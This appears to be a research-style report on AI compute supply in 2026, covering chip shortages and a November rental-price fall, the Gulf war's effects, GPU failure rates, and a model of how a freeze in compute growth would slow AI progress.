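OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, in the same year. Generating video takes far more computing power per request than answering in text, so closing Sora freed chips for other uses, though other factors may also have influenced the decision.

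Scarcity can also exclude people who do valuable work on small budgets. CNAS warns that academic researchers may not be able to afford the chips they need (see Section 8).

### Why chipmakers held back

Chipmakers could have prevented much of the 2026 shortage by investing more in 2023 and 2024. Instead, TSMC and the largest memory makers spent less on new capacity in those years than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already sharply increased demand for AI chips.

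Chipmakers had recently lost money by trusting a surge in orders. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, car and electronics makers canceled chip orders because they expected a recession. When demand recovered, chip factories had already committed their capacity to other customers. Carmakers could not finish cars worth tens of thousands of dollars because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and the industry lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Customers then over-ordered, as makers of gaming machines had during the first mining boom. Chipmakers expanded to meet these inflated orders and were left with idle factories and large losses.

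A chipmaker also has more to lose from building too much than from building too little. A company that builds too little gives up some sales but can charge more for what it makes, while one that builds too much may never recover the billions of dollars it spent on a factory. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that a careless expansion would be a disaster for TSMC.

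Other bottlenecks can weaken the signal to invest. CNAS points out that a company expecting a power shortage will order fewer chips because it could not run them all. Chipmakers then see less demand and build less, which leaves too few chips when the power shortage eases.

Chipmakers are now investing much more. TSMC has started production at its first plant in Arizona and plans five more, as part of a $165 billion investment. But customers have already booked the entire output of the fourth plant, although its construction had not begun by May 2026. Wei expected supply to catch up with demand no earlier than 2027. If a shock destroyed an existing fab, the new plants could replace some of the lost output, but their customers would have been counting on those chips in addition to their existing supply.

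### The reversal of November 2026

A "sudden overhang of supply" was testing the belief that demand for Nvidia's chips was unlimited, The Information reported on 30 November 2026 in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear unsold GPU servers, according to *AI算力市場變天？*, a summary of the article by the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews.

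| Chip and type of deal | Change in rent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| B300, Liquid Compute index | −7% from end of October to 24 November | The Business Times |
| B300, Ornn index of completed deals | −24% since mid-October | Parekh |
| H200, Ornn index | −16% since early November | Parekh |
| B200, Ornn index | −8.8% from 8 to 24 November | NOWnews |
| Blackwell chips in small clusters, SpaceX's asking price | −20% to −35% (from $15–15.50 to $10–12 an hour) | Parekh |
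| Two Blackwell chips, contracts of three to five years signed by Featherless AI | up to −20% against the October average | NOWnews |
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, multiyear contracts, according to one executive | −30% to −40% in recent weeks | NOWnews |

The figures differ widely, partly because most large deals are private. The steepest falls in the table come from one executive and one landlord. SpaceX had been charging small customers much more than Anthropic and Google paid, and its price cut only brought small customers down to about the same rate.

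There was other evidence of a surplus. At a trading event for GPU contracts in November, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. The cluster had only about 4 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so giving it up had a limited effect on Anthropic. According to UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, Anthropic also recently took on spare capacity from SpaceX, presumably at a good price.

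Several things seem to have caused the fall in rents. On 16 November the US government announced a rule against giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, effective three days later. Data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil that provide substantial computing power to Chinese customers now need US licenses to buy advanced American chips. Sellers soon put thousands of B300s on the market, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*, and Asian data centers tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers.

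But the rule cannot explain the whole fall, because Ornn's index for the B300 had already been declining for about a month. Expectations of new supply may have contributed. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and SpaceX had a reason to find tenants for its older chips before the new ones arrived.

Demand may also have been weaker than customers had planned for. Some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. UDN describes one well-known startup that was reselling capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Investors had also expected agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to work around the clock, but Ramp found that business use of AI still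 fell sharply at weekends, as ordinary card spending did.

It is too early to call this a glut. Renting a B300 on 24 November still cost 58 percent more than a year earlier, and SemiAnalysis noticed a small rebound in the last days of the month. According to UDN, TechCrunch reported on 3 December that the companies behind three rental indexes considered prices relatively stable. However, the indexes mostly cover neoclouds, and the largest cloud providers account for most GPU demand. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still described the world's computing infrastructure as badly underbuilt.

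A small surplus can also lower prices noticeably, for the same reason that a small shortage can raise them sharply. At an elasticity of 0.5, 4 percent more chips on the market would lower rents by 7 percent.

Inside China, by contrast, prices rose. In April 2026 a server with eight B300s cost around $1 million on the gray market, according to Reuters figures in TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. In late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price (Ferreira 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). The markup includes payment for the risk of smuggling, and the highest asking price may not be typical. Still, the two markets show that when a government withdraws access, chips become scarcer and more expensive for the excluded buyers and cheaper for others.

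### The war in the Gulf

Demand drove the chip market in 2026, but there was also a physical supply shock that year. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and most shipping stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. This cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which fabs use to cool silicon wafers. Iran also attacked data centers in neighboring countries.

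In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) considered what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months. The author, who stressed that he was not an expert on war or energy, predicted that chipmakers would get what they needed by outbidding other users and that the war would not be a major problem for AI.

**Electricity.** Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose about 70 percent, and Taiwan and South Korea, which make most AI chips and their memory, generate 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas. TSMC used about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but its bill was around $3 billion, less than 3 percent of its revenue. If the price of electricity rose tenfold, the bill would still be less than 30 percent of 2024 revenue, and TSMC would remain profitable because its operating margin was above 50 percent. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies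 estimated that a one-year closure could almost quadruple European gas prices, which is far less than a tenfold rise. Governments could also ration electricity, but Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other businesses before their fabs.

By one estimate, chipmaking uses 24 percent of the world's helium. If the supply fell by a third and chipmakers still bought all they needed, all other users together would have about 43 percent less, including hospitals with MRI machines and laboratories that cool superconductors. Chipmakers could probably afford to outbid them, although moving the gas to the right places might be difficult. South Korea said its reserves would last through June.

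Electricity prices affect data centers more than fabs, but chips are still most of a data center's cost. Powering an H100 costs about $1,000 a year in the United States, while renting one out earned more than $15,000 at the rates Epoch AI used. Owners would therefore keep existing data centers running through a large increase in energy prices. Planned data centers in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable, because a 10 to 20 percent increase in total costs could make some of them unprofitable.

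The direct attacks hit Oracle and Amazon data centers that were not built for AI, and interrupted Amazon's services. Iran also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI with a planned capacity of more than one gigawatt. Even so, the author doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers.

The author thought that lost Gulf investment might be the war's most important direct effect on AI. Gulf governments pay for their investments largely with oil and gas revenue, and they were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI. That was a lot for labs raising funds, but a small share of total spending on AI infrastructure, which was approaching $1 trillion a year.

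Later events were consistent with the forecast for chips. Nvidia's data-center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 110 percent from a year earlier, which would have been hard to achieve if fabs in Taiwan or South Korea had stopped for long. In May, CNAS attributed the chip shortage to limited capacity for making wafers and memory. The war had not fully ended by 1 December, when a peace agreement between the United States and Iran was still uncertain (Authers, 2026, *AI行情迎新多頭 但可能是最後一波*).

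This was a weaker test than it seems. A ceasefire on 8 April was supposed to reopen the strait, so chipmakers may never have faced the long closure the forecast assumed. Nvidia's sales are also poor evidence of how many data centers companies canceled in Europe, Asia or the Gulf.

The forecast also depended on chipmakers being able to outbid other users for gas and helium. That approach would not work if a shock hit TSMC's most advanced lines or the supply of HBM. AI companies already buy much of that output, so they would mostly be bidding against each other. The highest bidders would get the remaining chips, but the bidding would not produce any more of them.

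## How long would installed AI chips last if replacements stopped?

Most installed AI chips would probably still work several years after deliveries stopped. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, GPU faults interrupted the training at a rate of about 9 per 100 GPUs per year. Even if each fault had permanently disabled a chip, 76 percent would still work after three years at that rate, and small studies of permanent failures found far fewer. The world would lose much more compute from the missing deliveries than from chip failures. The length of the shortage would depend on how soon other factories could replace Taiwan's output, which estimates put at anywhere from about 20 months to 15 years.

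### Interruptions, failures and retirements

Owners lose the use of their chips in three ways. A job interruption is a fault that stops a training run, but the chip often works again after a restart. A permanent failure leaves the chip dead or in need of parts that nobody can supply. A retirement happens when the owner switches off a working chip because a newer one is cheaper to run. If nobody could buy new chips, owners would have little reason to retire working ones, so only permanent failures would remove much compute.

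Interruptions are common because thousands of GPUs train a large model in lockstep, so one fault can stop them all. Engineers then reload a checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model, and resume training. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. Many of the remaining faults need only a GPU reset or a server reboot. Some faults start outside the hardware. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that 46 percent of maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs concerned software, 41 percent hardware and 13 percent the building or its environment.

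Operators typically retire AI chips after about three years, when warranties end, though many of the chips still work. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 retired chips second-hand and ran them for a year.

### How often do chips fail?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 of Meta's H100s. It attributes 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, which together come to about 9 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. The paper's table also gives the share caused by faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent, but 148 is 35.3 percent of 419. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the rate is about 8 per 100. The rate at which chips died was probably lower, since one GPU can interrupt a run several times and then recover.

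Meta's later figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, and attributes 30 percent of them to GPU memory or faulty GPU computation. If each server holds eight GPUs, those GPU-related interruptions come to about 3 per 100 GPUs a year. The paper credits the improvement partly to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. This makes the comparison harder, because an isolated GPU no longer interrupts the job but may still be a lost chip.

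Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 17 failures among 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs over 55 days in 2025. Ten came with a GPU error code. Nvidia recommends a restart, a reset or a reboot for each of those codes, so the ten failures may not have permanently disabled any chips.

Older supercomputers have longer records. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 18,688 GPUs, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation. In the version of those records used in *SSH-Net* (2026), the first failure was a memory error for 3,093 of 19,319 GPUs and a loss of contact with the server for 1,127.

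*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 848 A40 and A100 GPUs over 855 days at the Delta supercomputer in Illinois. Six GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors and four had failed memory repairs, and the operators probably replaced them.

| Source | Hardware | What the rate counts | Rate per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 504 B200s | Faults with a GPU error code | 13% |
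| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from GPU or memory faults | 9% |
| *SSH-Net* | Titan's GPUs | First failures | 4% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPU or memory faults | 3% |
| Cao and colleagues | 128 V100s | Dead GPUs (one) | 0.8% |
| Cui and colleagues | 848 A40s and A100s | GPUs probably replaced for memory faults (at most ten) | 0.5% |

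The rates in the top four rows include faults that chips recovered from. The two lowest rates come closest to counting only permanent failures, but both are weak evidence about a modern fleet. Cao and colleagues removed bad cards before they started, and with only 128 GPUs, a true annual failure rate of 3 percent would produce one failure or none in about one year out of ten. Cui and colleagues counted errors rather than replacements, so they could have missed GPUs that failed in other ways.

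IBM's reported hardware failure rate looks much worse, at 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor (*ReviveMoE*, 2026). The unit is unclear. If the rate is per GPU, 22 to 46 percent of GPUs would fail within a year. If it is per server of eight GPUs, and each failure involved one GPU, about 3 to 8 percent would.

None of these sources counts dead chips across a large fleet of recent AI accelerators. Most of the evidence falls between 1 and 9 percent a year, and the permanent failure rate is probably nearer the low end.

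### What breaks, and why heat and age matter

Memory caused 23 percent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, more than any other cause. Kim and colleagues report that one production study found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU in H100s as in A100s, perhaps because H100s carry more memory. Operators cannot simply fit a new memory stack, because the memory is in the same package as the processor. However, recent GPUs can replace a bad row of memory with a spare one or stop using the damaged part. On Delta, these features kept the GPU running after 71 percent of uncorrectable memory errors.

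Other parts of the GPU caused more problems on Delta than memory did. The least reliable was a small processor that handles control tasks, and almost every error there disabled the GPU until someone reset it or rebooted the server. The links between GPUs also had frequent errors and were the most common identified cause of failure in Lablup's cluster. Power supplies and cooling equipment rarely stopped a job directly. Power supplies caused three of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions, and cooling caused two of more than 600 in Meta's later job.

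Failures are also concentrated in a few bad machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, and one GPU produced 99 percent of Delta's worst type of memory error. Many faults appear early. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a cluster of newly introduced accelerators, the longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July as engineers automated fault detection and repair. A fleet that received no new chips would have fewer of these early problems over time.

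But the installed chips would also grow older, and age can expose defects, as it did in the Titan supercomputer. Titan's GPUs began failing in 2016, four years after it entered service, because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the research. GPUs that were farther from the cool air or more heavily used failed sooner. At recent growth rates, about 85 percent of the world's AI compute is less than two years old, so a similar defect in a popular chip might not have caused failures yet.

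### How fast would the stock shrink?

The simplest model assumes that the same fraction of the surviving chips fails every year. The share still working after *t* years is then:

*S*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>

Here *h* is the yearly failure rate. At 9 percent, the share after three years is *e*<sup>−0.27</sup>, or 76 percent.

| Yearly failure rate | After one year | After three years | After five years |
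|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 9% | 91% | 76% | 64% |

If deliveries stopped, the world would lose far more chips to missed growth than to failures. Suppose it has 100 chips and expects 260 a year from now, based on the growth rate in Section 1. If deliveries stop and 9 percent of chips fail each year, it will have 91. Of the 169 missing chips, 160 would never have been delivered and nine would have failed.

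Because the stock of AI chips had been growing so fast, even heavy losses would set it back only a few months. If 9 percent of chips failed each year, after three years the world would have as much compute as it had about three and a half months before the shock. Five years of such losses would set it back less than six months.

If the failure rate rose with age, the effect would be greatest in a long shock. In a hypothetical case where the rate started at 3 percent a year and doubled annually, 81 percent of the chips would survive three years but only 39 percent would survive five.

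### How operators could stretch a fleet

Companies already keep some hardware in reserve. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use, and Cao and colleagues provided 10 percent extra GPUs. Delta's servers were available 99.5 percent of the time, and Cui and colleagues project that a large job on such machines would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than it uses. Operators could use their spares in a shortage, but only once.

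**Stripping broken servers for parts.** One failed GPU can idle the seven working ones in the same server. At a failure rate of 3 percent a year, 91 percent of GPUs would still work after three years, but only 49 percent of eight-GPU servers would have all eight working. Some jobs could run on seven, and operators could restore most of the incomplete servers by moving working GPUs between them. This is easiest when each GPU is a separate module, as in the cluster built by Cao and colleagues. They also replaced five CPUs and two network cards during the year, so the other parts of a stripped server would be useful too.

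Titan's record suggests that GPUs last longer when they run cooler and are used less heavily. Operators could run chips cooler by limiting the power each one draws, though this would slow them down somewhat. Nobody seems to have published how many years this would add to a modern accelerator's life.

Better software could recover much of the compute lost to faults. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving only 44 percent of the time for training. Their method divides the GPUs into groups that each train a copy of the model, so the other groups can continue while one recovers. This raises training time to 80 percent, which for that job is like having about 1.8 times as many chips. The researchers tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs, and smaller jobs have much less to gain. The 32,000-GPU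 job, for example, already spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training.

Operators would rely more on repairs if replacements stopped, but repairs could also become harder to get. The operators in *SIGMA* waited mainly for outside servicing of their accelerators, and many of IBM's failures also required the vendor's help. If a vendor repairs servers by sending replacement GPUs, a halt in chip production would eventually stop the repairs too.

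### Are old chips worth keeping?

Cao and colleagues paid about $200 each in 2024 for Nvidia V100s, a model released in 2018. By March 2026 the price had fallen to $60, 99.4 percent below the launch price. The A100, released in 2020, had lost 84 percent. These prices suggest that old chips lose most of their value even during an AI boom.

H100 rental prices, however, were higher in May 2026 than several years earlier (see Section 3). Age probably explains the difference. The H100 is only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while the V100 has about an eighth of the H100's computing power and too little memory to hold a large model alone. The 2026 shortage made recent chips more valuable but did not restore the value of very old ones.

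Electricity explains much of the V100's low price. Cao and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion parameters and found that, at American prices, the electricity for a million tokens cost about 20 cents on V100s and about one cent on H100s. But one provider was charging 88 cents per million tokens for a similar model, so revenue from V100s could still have covered their electricity. In a severe shortage, owners would have good reason to keep such chips running.

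At recent growth rates, chips more than three years old provide less than 6 percent of total compute, so keeping them running longer would not add much. Longer service lives would matter more for the H100s and newer chips that owners would otherwise replace during the shock.

### How soon could production return?

Replacing Taiwan's factories would take much longer than waiting for a blockade to end, and the published estimates differ by a factor of nine. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites both the lowest and the highest. The lowest comes from a report that estimated other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The highest comes from a discussion that predicted world microprocessor output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

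The estimates describe different recoveries. Catching up with TSMC could mean making equally advanced chips in much smaller numbers. Since new fabs take years to build, a recovery within 20 months would have to rely on plants that already exist or are nearly finished. The 15-year figure covers the whole chip industry and assumes the world would have to rebuild Taiwan's specialized suppliers and engineering knowledge as well as its fabs.

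TSMC's engineers may be the hardest part of its operation to replace. Much of the company's advantage reportedly comes from its staff and from knowledge held by a few people. Recovery would be faster if they could leave Taiwan and work elsewhere, but if a war killed them or trapped them there, new fabs might produce a high share of defective chips for years.

Three groups of plants could supply part of the loss.

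- **TSMC in Arizona** has only one of its six planned plants in production. These plants use TSMC's own methods, so they could probably take over some orders with the least redesign. They would also lose support from engineers in Taiwan, and their wafers would still need advanced packaging.
- **Samsung** makes both logic chips and HBM in South Korea. A chip designed for TSMC's process would need substantial redesign before Samsung could print it.
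- **Intel** has fabs in the United States. Designers would face the same redesign, and the essay is cautious about how much Intel could produce.

Samsung, Intel and others together make only about a tenth of the world's most advanced chips. Production in Arizona would add to that. According to the essay, a war could also disrupt these plants, for example through cyberattacks on American fabs.

### Two paths for the world's compute

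A small amount of surviving production could keep the stock from shrinking. Of every 100 chips in the world, about 62 arrived in the past year (Section 1). If 3 percent fail each year, replacing them takes three new chips, or about 5 percent of the past year's deliveries. At 9 percent, it takes nine, or about 15 percent. If factories outside Taiwan made a tenth of the old supply, they could replace the losses at the lower failure rate but not at the higher one.

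In the mild case, 3 percent of chips fail each year. Surviving plants deliver chips at a tenth of the past year's rate for 20 months, after which production returns to its old level. This generously assumes that the 20-month estimate covers the recovery of volume as well as technology. In the severe case, 9 percent of chips fail each year, and no new AI chips arrive for five years because the other fabs lack packaging or essential supplies from Taiwan. Both cases start with 100 installed chips and leave out those sold but not yet installed.

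| Years after the shock | Planned stock | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 103 | 91 |
| 2 | 676 | 125 | 84 |
| 3 | 1,758 | 182 | 76 |
| 5 | – | 290 | 64 |

The table leaves out the plan for year five because it would require almost 120 times today's compute, which limits on electricity and money would probably prevent even without a shock.

In the mild case, the world never has less compute than it started with, but after three years it has only about a tenth of the planned amount. It reaches the level planned for the end of the first year about four and a half years after the shock, or sooner if production starts growing again after the 20 months.

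In the severe case, the number of working chips would decline slowly. If the disruption lasted 15 years, the longest estimate, and chips failed at a constant rate, about 26 percent would remain. The share would probably be lower, since old hardware tends to fail more often.

The return of production matters more than the failure rate. With a failure rate of 9 percent instead of 3, the mild case would still have 162 chips after three years. With a rate of 3 percent instead of 9, the severe case would have 91.

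## How much would AI progress slow if computing power stopped growing?

AI progress would probably slow sharply if compute stopped growing, but it would not stop. Labs could keep enlarging their biggest training runs for about a year by taking chips from other work, and researchers would still find better methods. One simple model implies that two years with a frozen stock of chips would bring about as much progress as six months of normal growth, or about a year's worth if labs moved many of their chips into training. The model assumes that research depends more on compute than on researchers. If AI systems can do more of the research themselves, the slowdown would be milder.

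### How much compute a lab could move into training

Final training runs use only a small share of a lab's compute (Section 1), so labs could enlarge them even if their total compute stopped growing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

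Denain and Wu then checked two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the computation used to train each released model, converted it to dollars at assumed rental prices, and compared the total with what each company spent on R&D compute. Final training runs took a larger share of that spending at MiniMax than at OpenAI, but this result depends on a rough estimate for one family of models, Hailuo. Excluding Hailuo lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6 to 12.2 percent.

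Labs also differ in how they divide compute between R&D and inference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, though it calls the figures somewhat speculative. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives firmer numbers. At least 66 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

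| Lab | R&D share of compute spending | Final runs' share of R&D compute | Largest possible increase in final runs, using R&D chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About half (2025) | 9.6% (2024) | 10 times |
| Z.ai | 95% (first half of 2025) | 12.3% (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 8 times |
| MiniMax | 79% (first nine months of 2025) | 22.6% (late 2024 to late 2025) | 4 times |
| Anthropic | 60% (2025), at least 66% (first half of 2026) | Not known | Not known |

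The last column shows what would happen if a lab stopped every experiment and used all its R&D chips for final runs. That would be self-defeating, because labs use experiments to learn what to train. OpenAI could instead give final runs half of its R&D compute, which would allow runs about five times larger and cut the compute for experiments by about 45 percent. Training compute would then keep its fivefold yearly growth for one more year.

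The available increase for a single model may be larger, because Epoch AI's 9.6 percent covers every model that OpenAI released over about a year, and the biggest run took only part of that. But these are shares of a year's compute, and a run may occupy many of a lab's chips for a few months. A run that uses 40 percent of the R&D chips for three months takes 10 percent of the year's R&D compute. A run that took half of the year's R&D compute would need all of the R&D chips for six months. Part of the increase would therefore come from longer runs, and new models would come out less often.

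Taking chips from customers would free less compute than cutting experiments would. Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, and at most 7 percent on free use. Moving all of that into R&D would have raised R&D compute by only about half. It would also have ended the company's revenue, which came to almost $7 for each dollar spent on compute for paying customers.

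Growing customer demand could also take chips away from research (Section 1). Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource" and does not disclose how it decides the split between research and customers. Its revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, so the chips needed to serve customers do not grow in proportion to sales. That gap may partly reflect scarcity, since Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had.

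Some labs may also have entered 2026 with room to scale up training runs on hardware they already had. OpenAI historically used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT, but GPT-5 was an exception. Epoch AI noted that labs kept building data centers while training runs grew more slowly, which left more compute available relative to the size of a run. It expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long. A lab that had already used this spare compute would be less able to respond to a shock.

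### A model that ties progress to compute

Compute contributes to AI progress through larger training runs and through the experiments labs use to test improved methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines both effects in a model of how AI capability would respond if compute grew more slowly.

They measured capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations. The first is:

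*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training, and *A* measures algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that achieve the same performance with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed, *A* doubles. The product *A* × *C* is effective compute, and *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how methods improve:

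*dA*/*dt* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*b*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

*E* is the compute used for experiments, and *λ* measures how much faster methods improve when *E* grows. The constant *b*, written β in the paper, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is zero, constant experimental compute produces the same percentage improvement every year. If *b* is positive, each equal percentage improvement takes more experiments than the one before.

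If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, growth in *A* settles at *λ*/*b* times that rate. When methods improve faster than this, ideas get harder to find faster than compute grows, and progress slows. When methods improve more slowly, the extra compute speeds them up. Ho and Whitfill estimate *λ*/*b* at about 0.95 for OpenAI, so methods improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

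Whitfill and colleagues then used the fact that time horizons and R&D compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this is possible only if *F* is a power function, which means that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. They estimated that each doubling lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent. If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon.

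This matters even for a mild shock, such as chip deliveries staying at the past year's total (one of the cases in Section 1). The chip stock would then grow 62 percent in the first year instead of 160 percent, which is half as fast on the model's logarithmic scale. If labs' compute grew at the same rate as the world's, the doubling time would rise from seven months to 14. In the second year, the stock would grow 38 percent and the doubling time would be about 21 months.

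### How well does the model fit?

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes, trained with nearly the same methods, so *A* stays fixed while *C* varies. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

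The lines were roughly straight across about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in the 30 data points. The lines flattened for the largest models, perhaps because developers trained them on too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent.

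The researchers acknowledge that the test is limited. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and they measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. Some flattening also remained in the data after the correction. The test does not cover the second equation, because the methods did not change within a model family.

The forecast used OpenAI's spending plans, as reported by The Information, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under the old trend, a model would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2029. With the slower growth in compute, it would do so in 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

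The delays would be longer if the benefit of extra compute shrinks as compute grows. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed this, their estimate of the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability rose from two years to seven.

The forecast's calendar dates are out of date because time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. If compute growth did not speed up by as much, something outside the model also contributed, such as better training methods or AI systems that help with research. The delays are still useful for comparing two paths that start from the same point.

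### What if compute stopped growing altogether?

If compute stopped growing, methods would take years to adjust and would keep improving in the meantime, so time horizons would not stop growing immediately. The proportional rule implies that they would, because it describes growth only after methods have adjusted to a steady rise in compute. Whitfill and colleagues could ignore the adjustment because it takes only months when compute is growing quickly.

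The second equation shows how. With experimental compute constant, the only thing that changes the speed of progress is that ideas get harder to find. If methods were improving at a rate *g* when the freeze began, the equation becomes:

*dA*/*dt* = *g* × *A*<sub>0</sub> × (*A*/*A*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>1−*b*</sup>

and its solution is:

*A*(*t*) = *A*<sub>0</sub> × (1 + *bgt*)<sup>1/*b*</sup>

*A*<sub>0</sub> is the level of algorithmic progress at the start, and *t* is the number of years since then. Whitfill and colleagues do not derive this formula, and they estimate the ratio *λ*/*b* rather than *b* itself. The results below are therefore illustrative and assume *b* = 1 and *g* = 1.25, which corresponds to a 3.5-fold improvement in methods each year before the freeze.

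| Length of freeze | Algorithmic gain in a freeze | Algorithmic gain without a freeze | Time horizon in a freeze | Time horizon without a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 times | 3.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 3.5 times | 12 times | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 3 years | 4.8 times | 43 times | 2.0 times | 33 times |

Growth in the time horizon slows more than progress in methods because it also depends on growth in training compute, which stops and had provided about half of the growth in effective compute. The last column assumes that R&D compute would otherwise have grown 3.7-fold a year, the rate that produces *g* = 1.25 when *λ*/*b* is 0.95. This assumption gives a doubling time of about seven months, in line with the old trend.

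About ten months after computing power stopped growing, methods would be improving at half their original rate. Two years without growth in computing power would lengthen time horizons as much as six months of normal growth would, and a third year would add only about six weeks' worth.

These results depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Methods would improve 5-fold in two years with *b* = 0.5 and 2.4-fold with *b* = 2, both far below the 12-fold trend. The results also depend on the starting rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, a two-year freeze would reduce the gain from 100-fold to 5.6-fold, a larger loss relative to trend.

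Moving chips into training would soften the freeze. If a lab gave final runs half of its R&D compute, as in the OpenAI example, the runs would be about five times larger, but methods would improve about 43 percent more slowly because less compute would be left for experiments. The time horizon would still grow about threefold in two years, instead of 1.8-fold. Threefold growth is about a year of normal progress. In the model, half is close to the best share for final runs in a long freeze when *λ* is 0.95.

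Nearly all of this gain would come early. If the lab could start the larger run at once, the first year of the freeze would yield about ten months of normal progress and the second only about two. Outsiders might therefore see little sign of a shock in new models for about a year, and the lab might put off hard decisions. Chips that companies had bought but not yet installed would delay the slowdown further.

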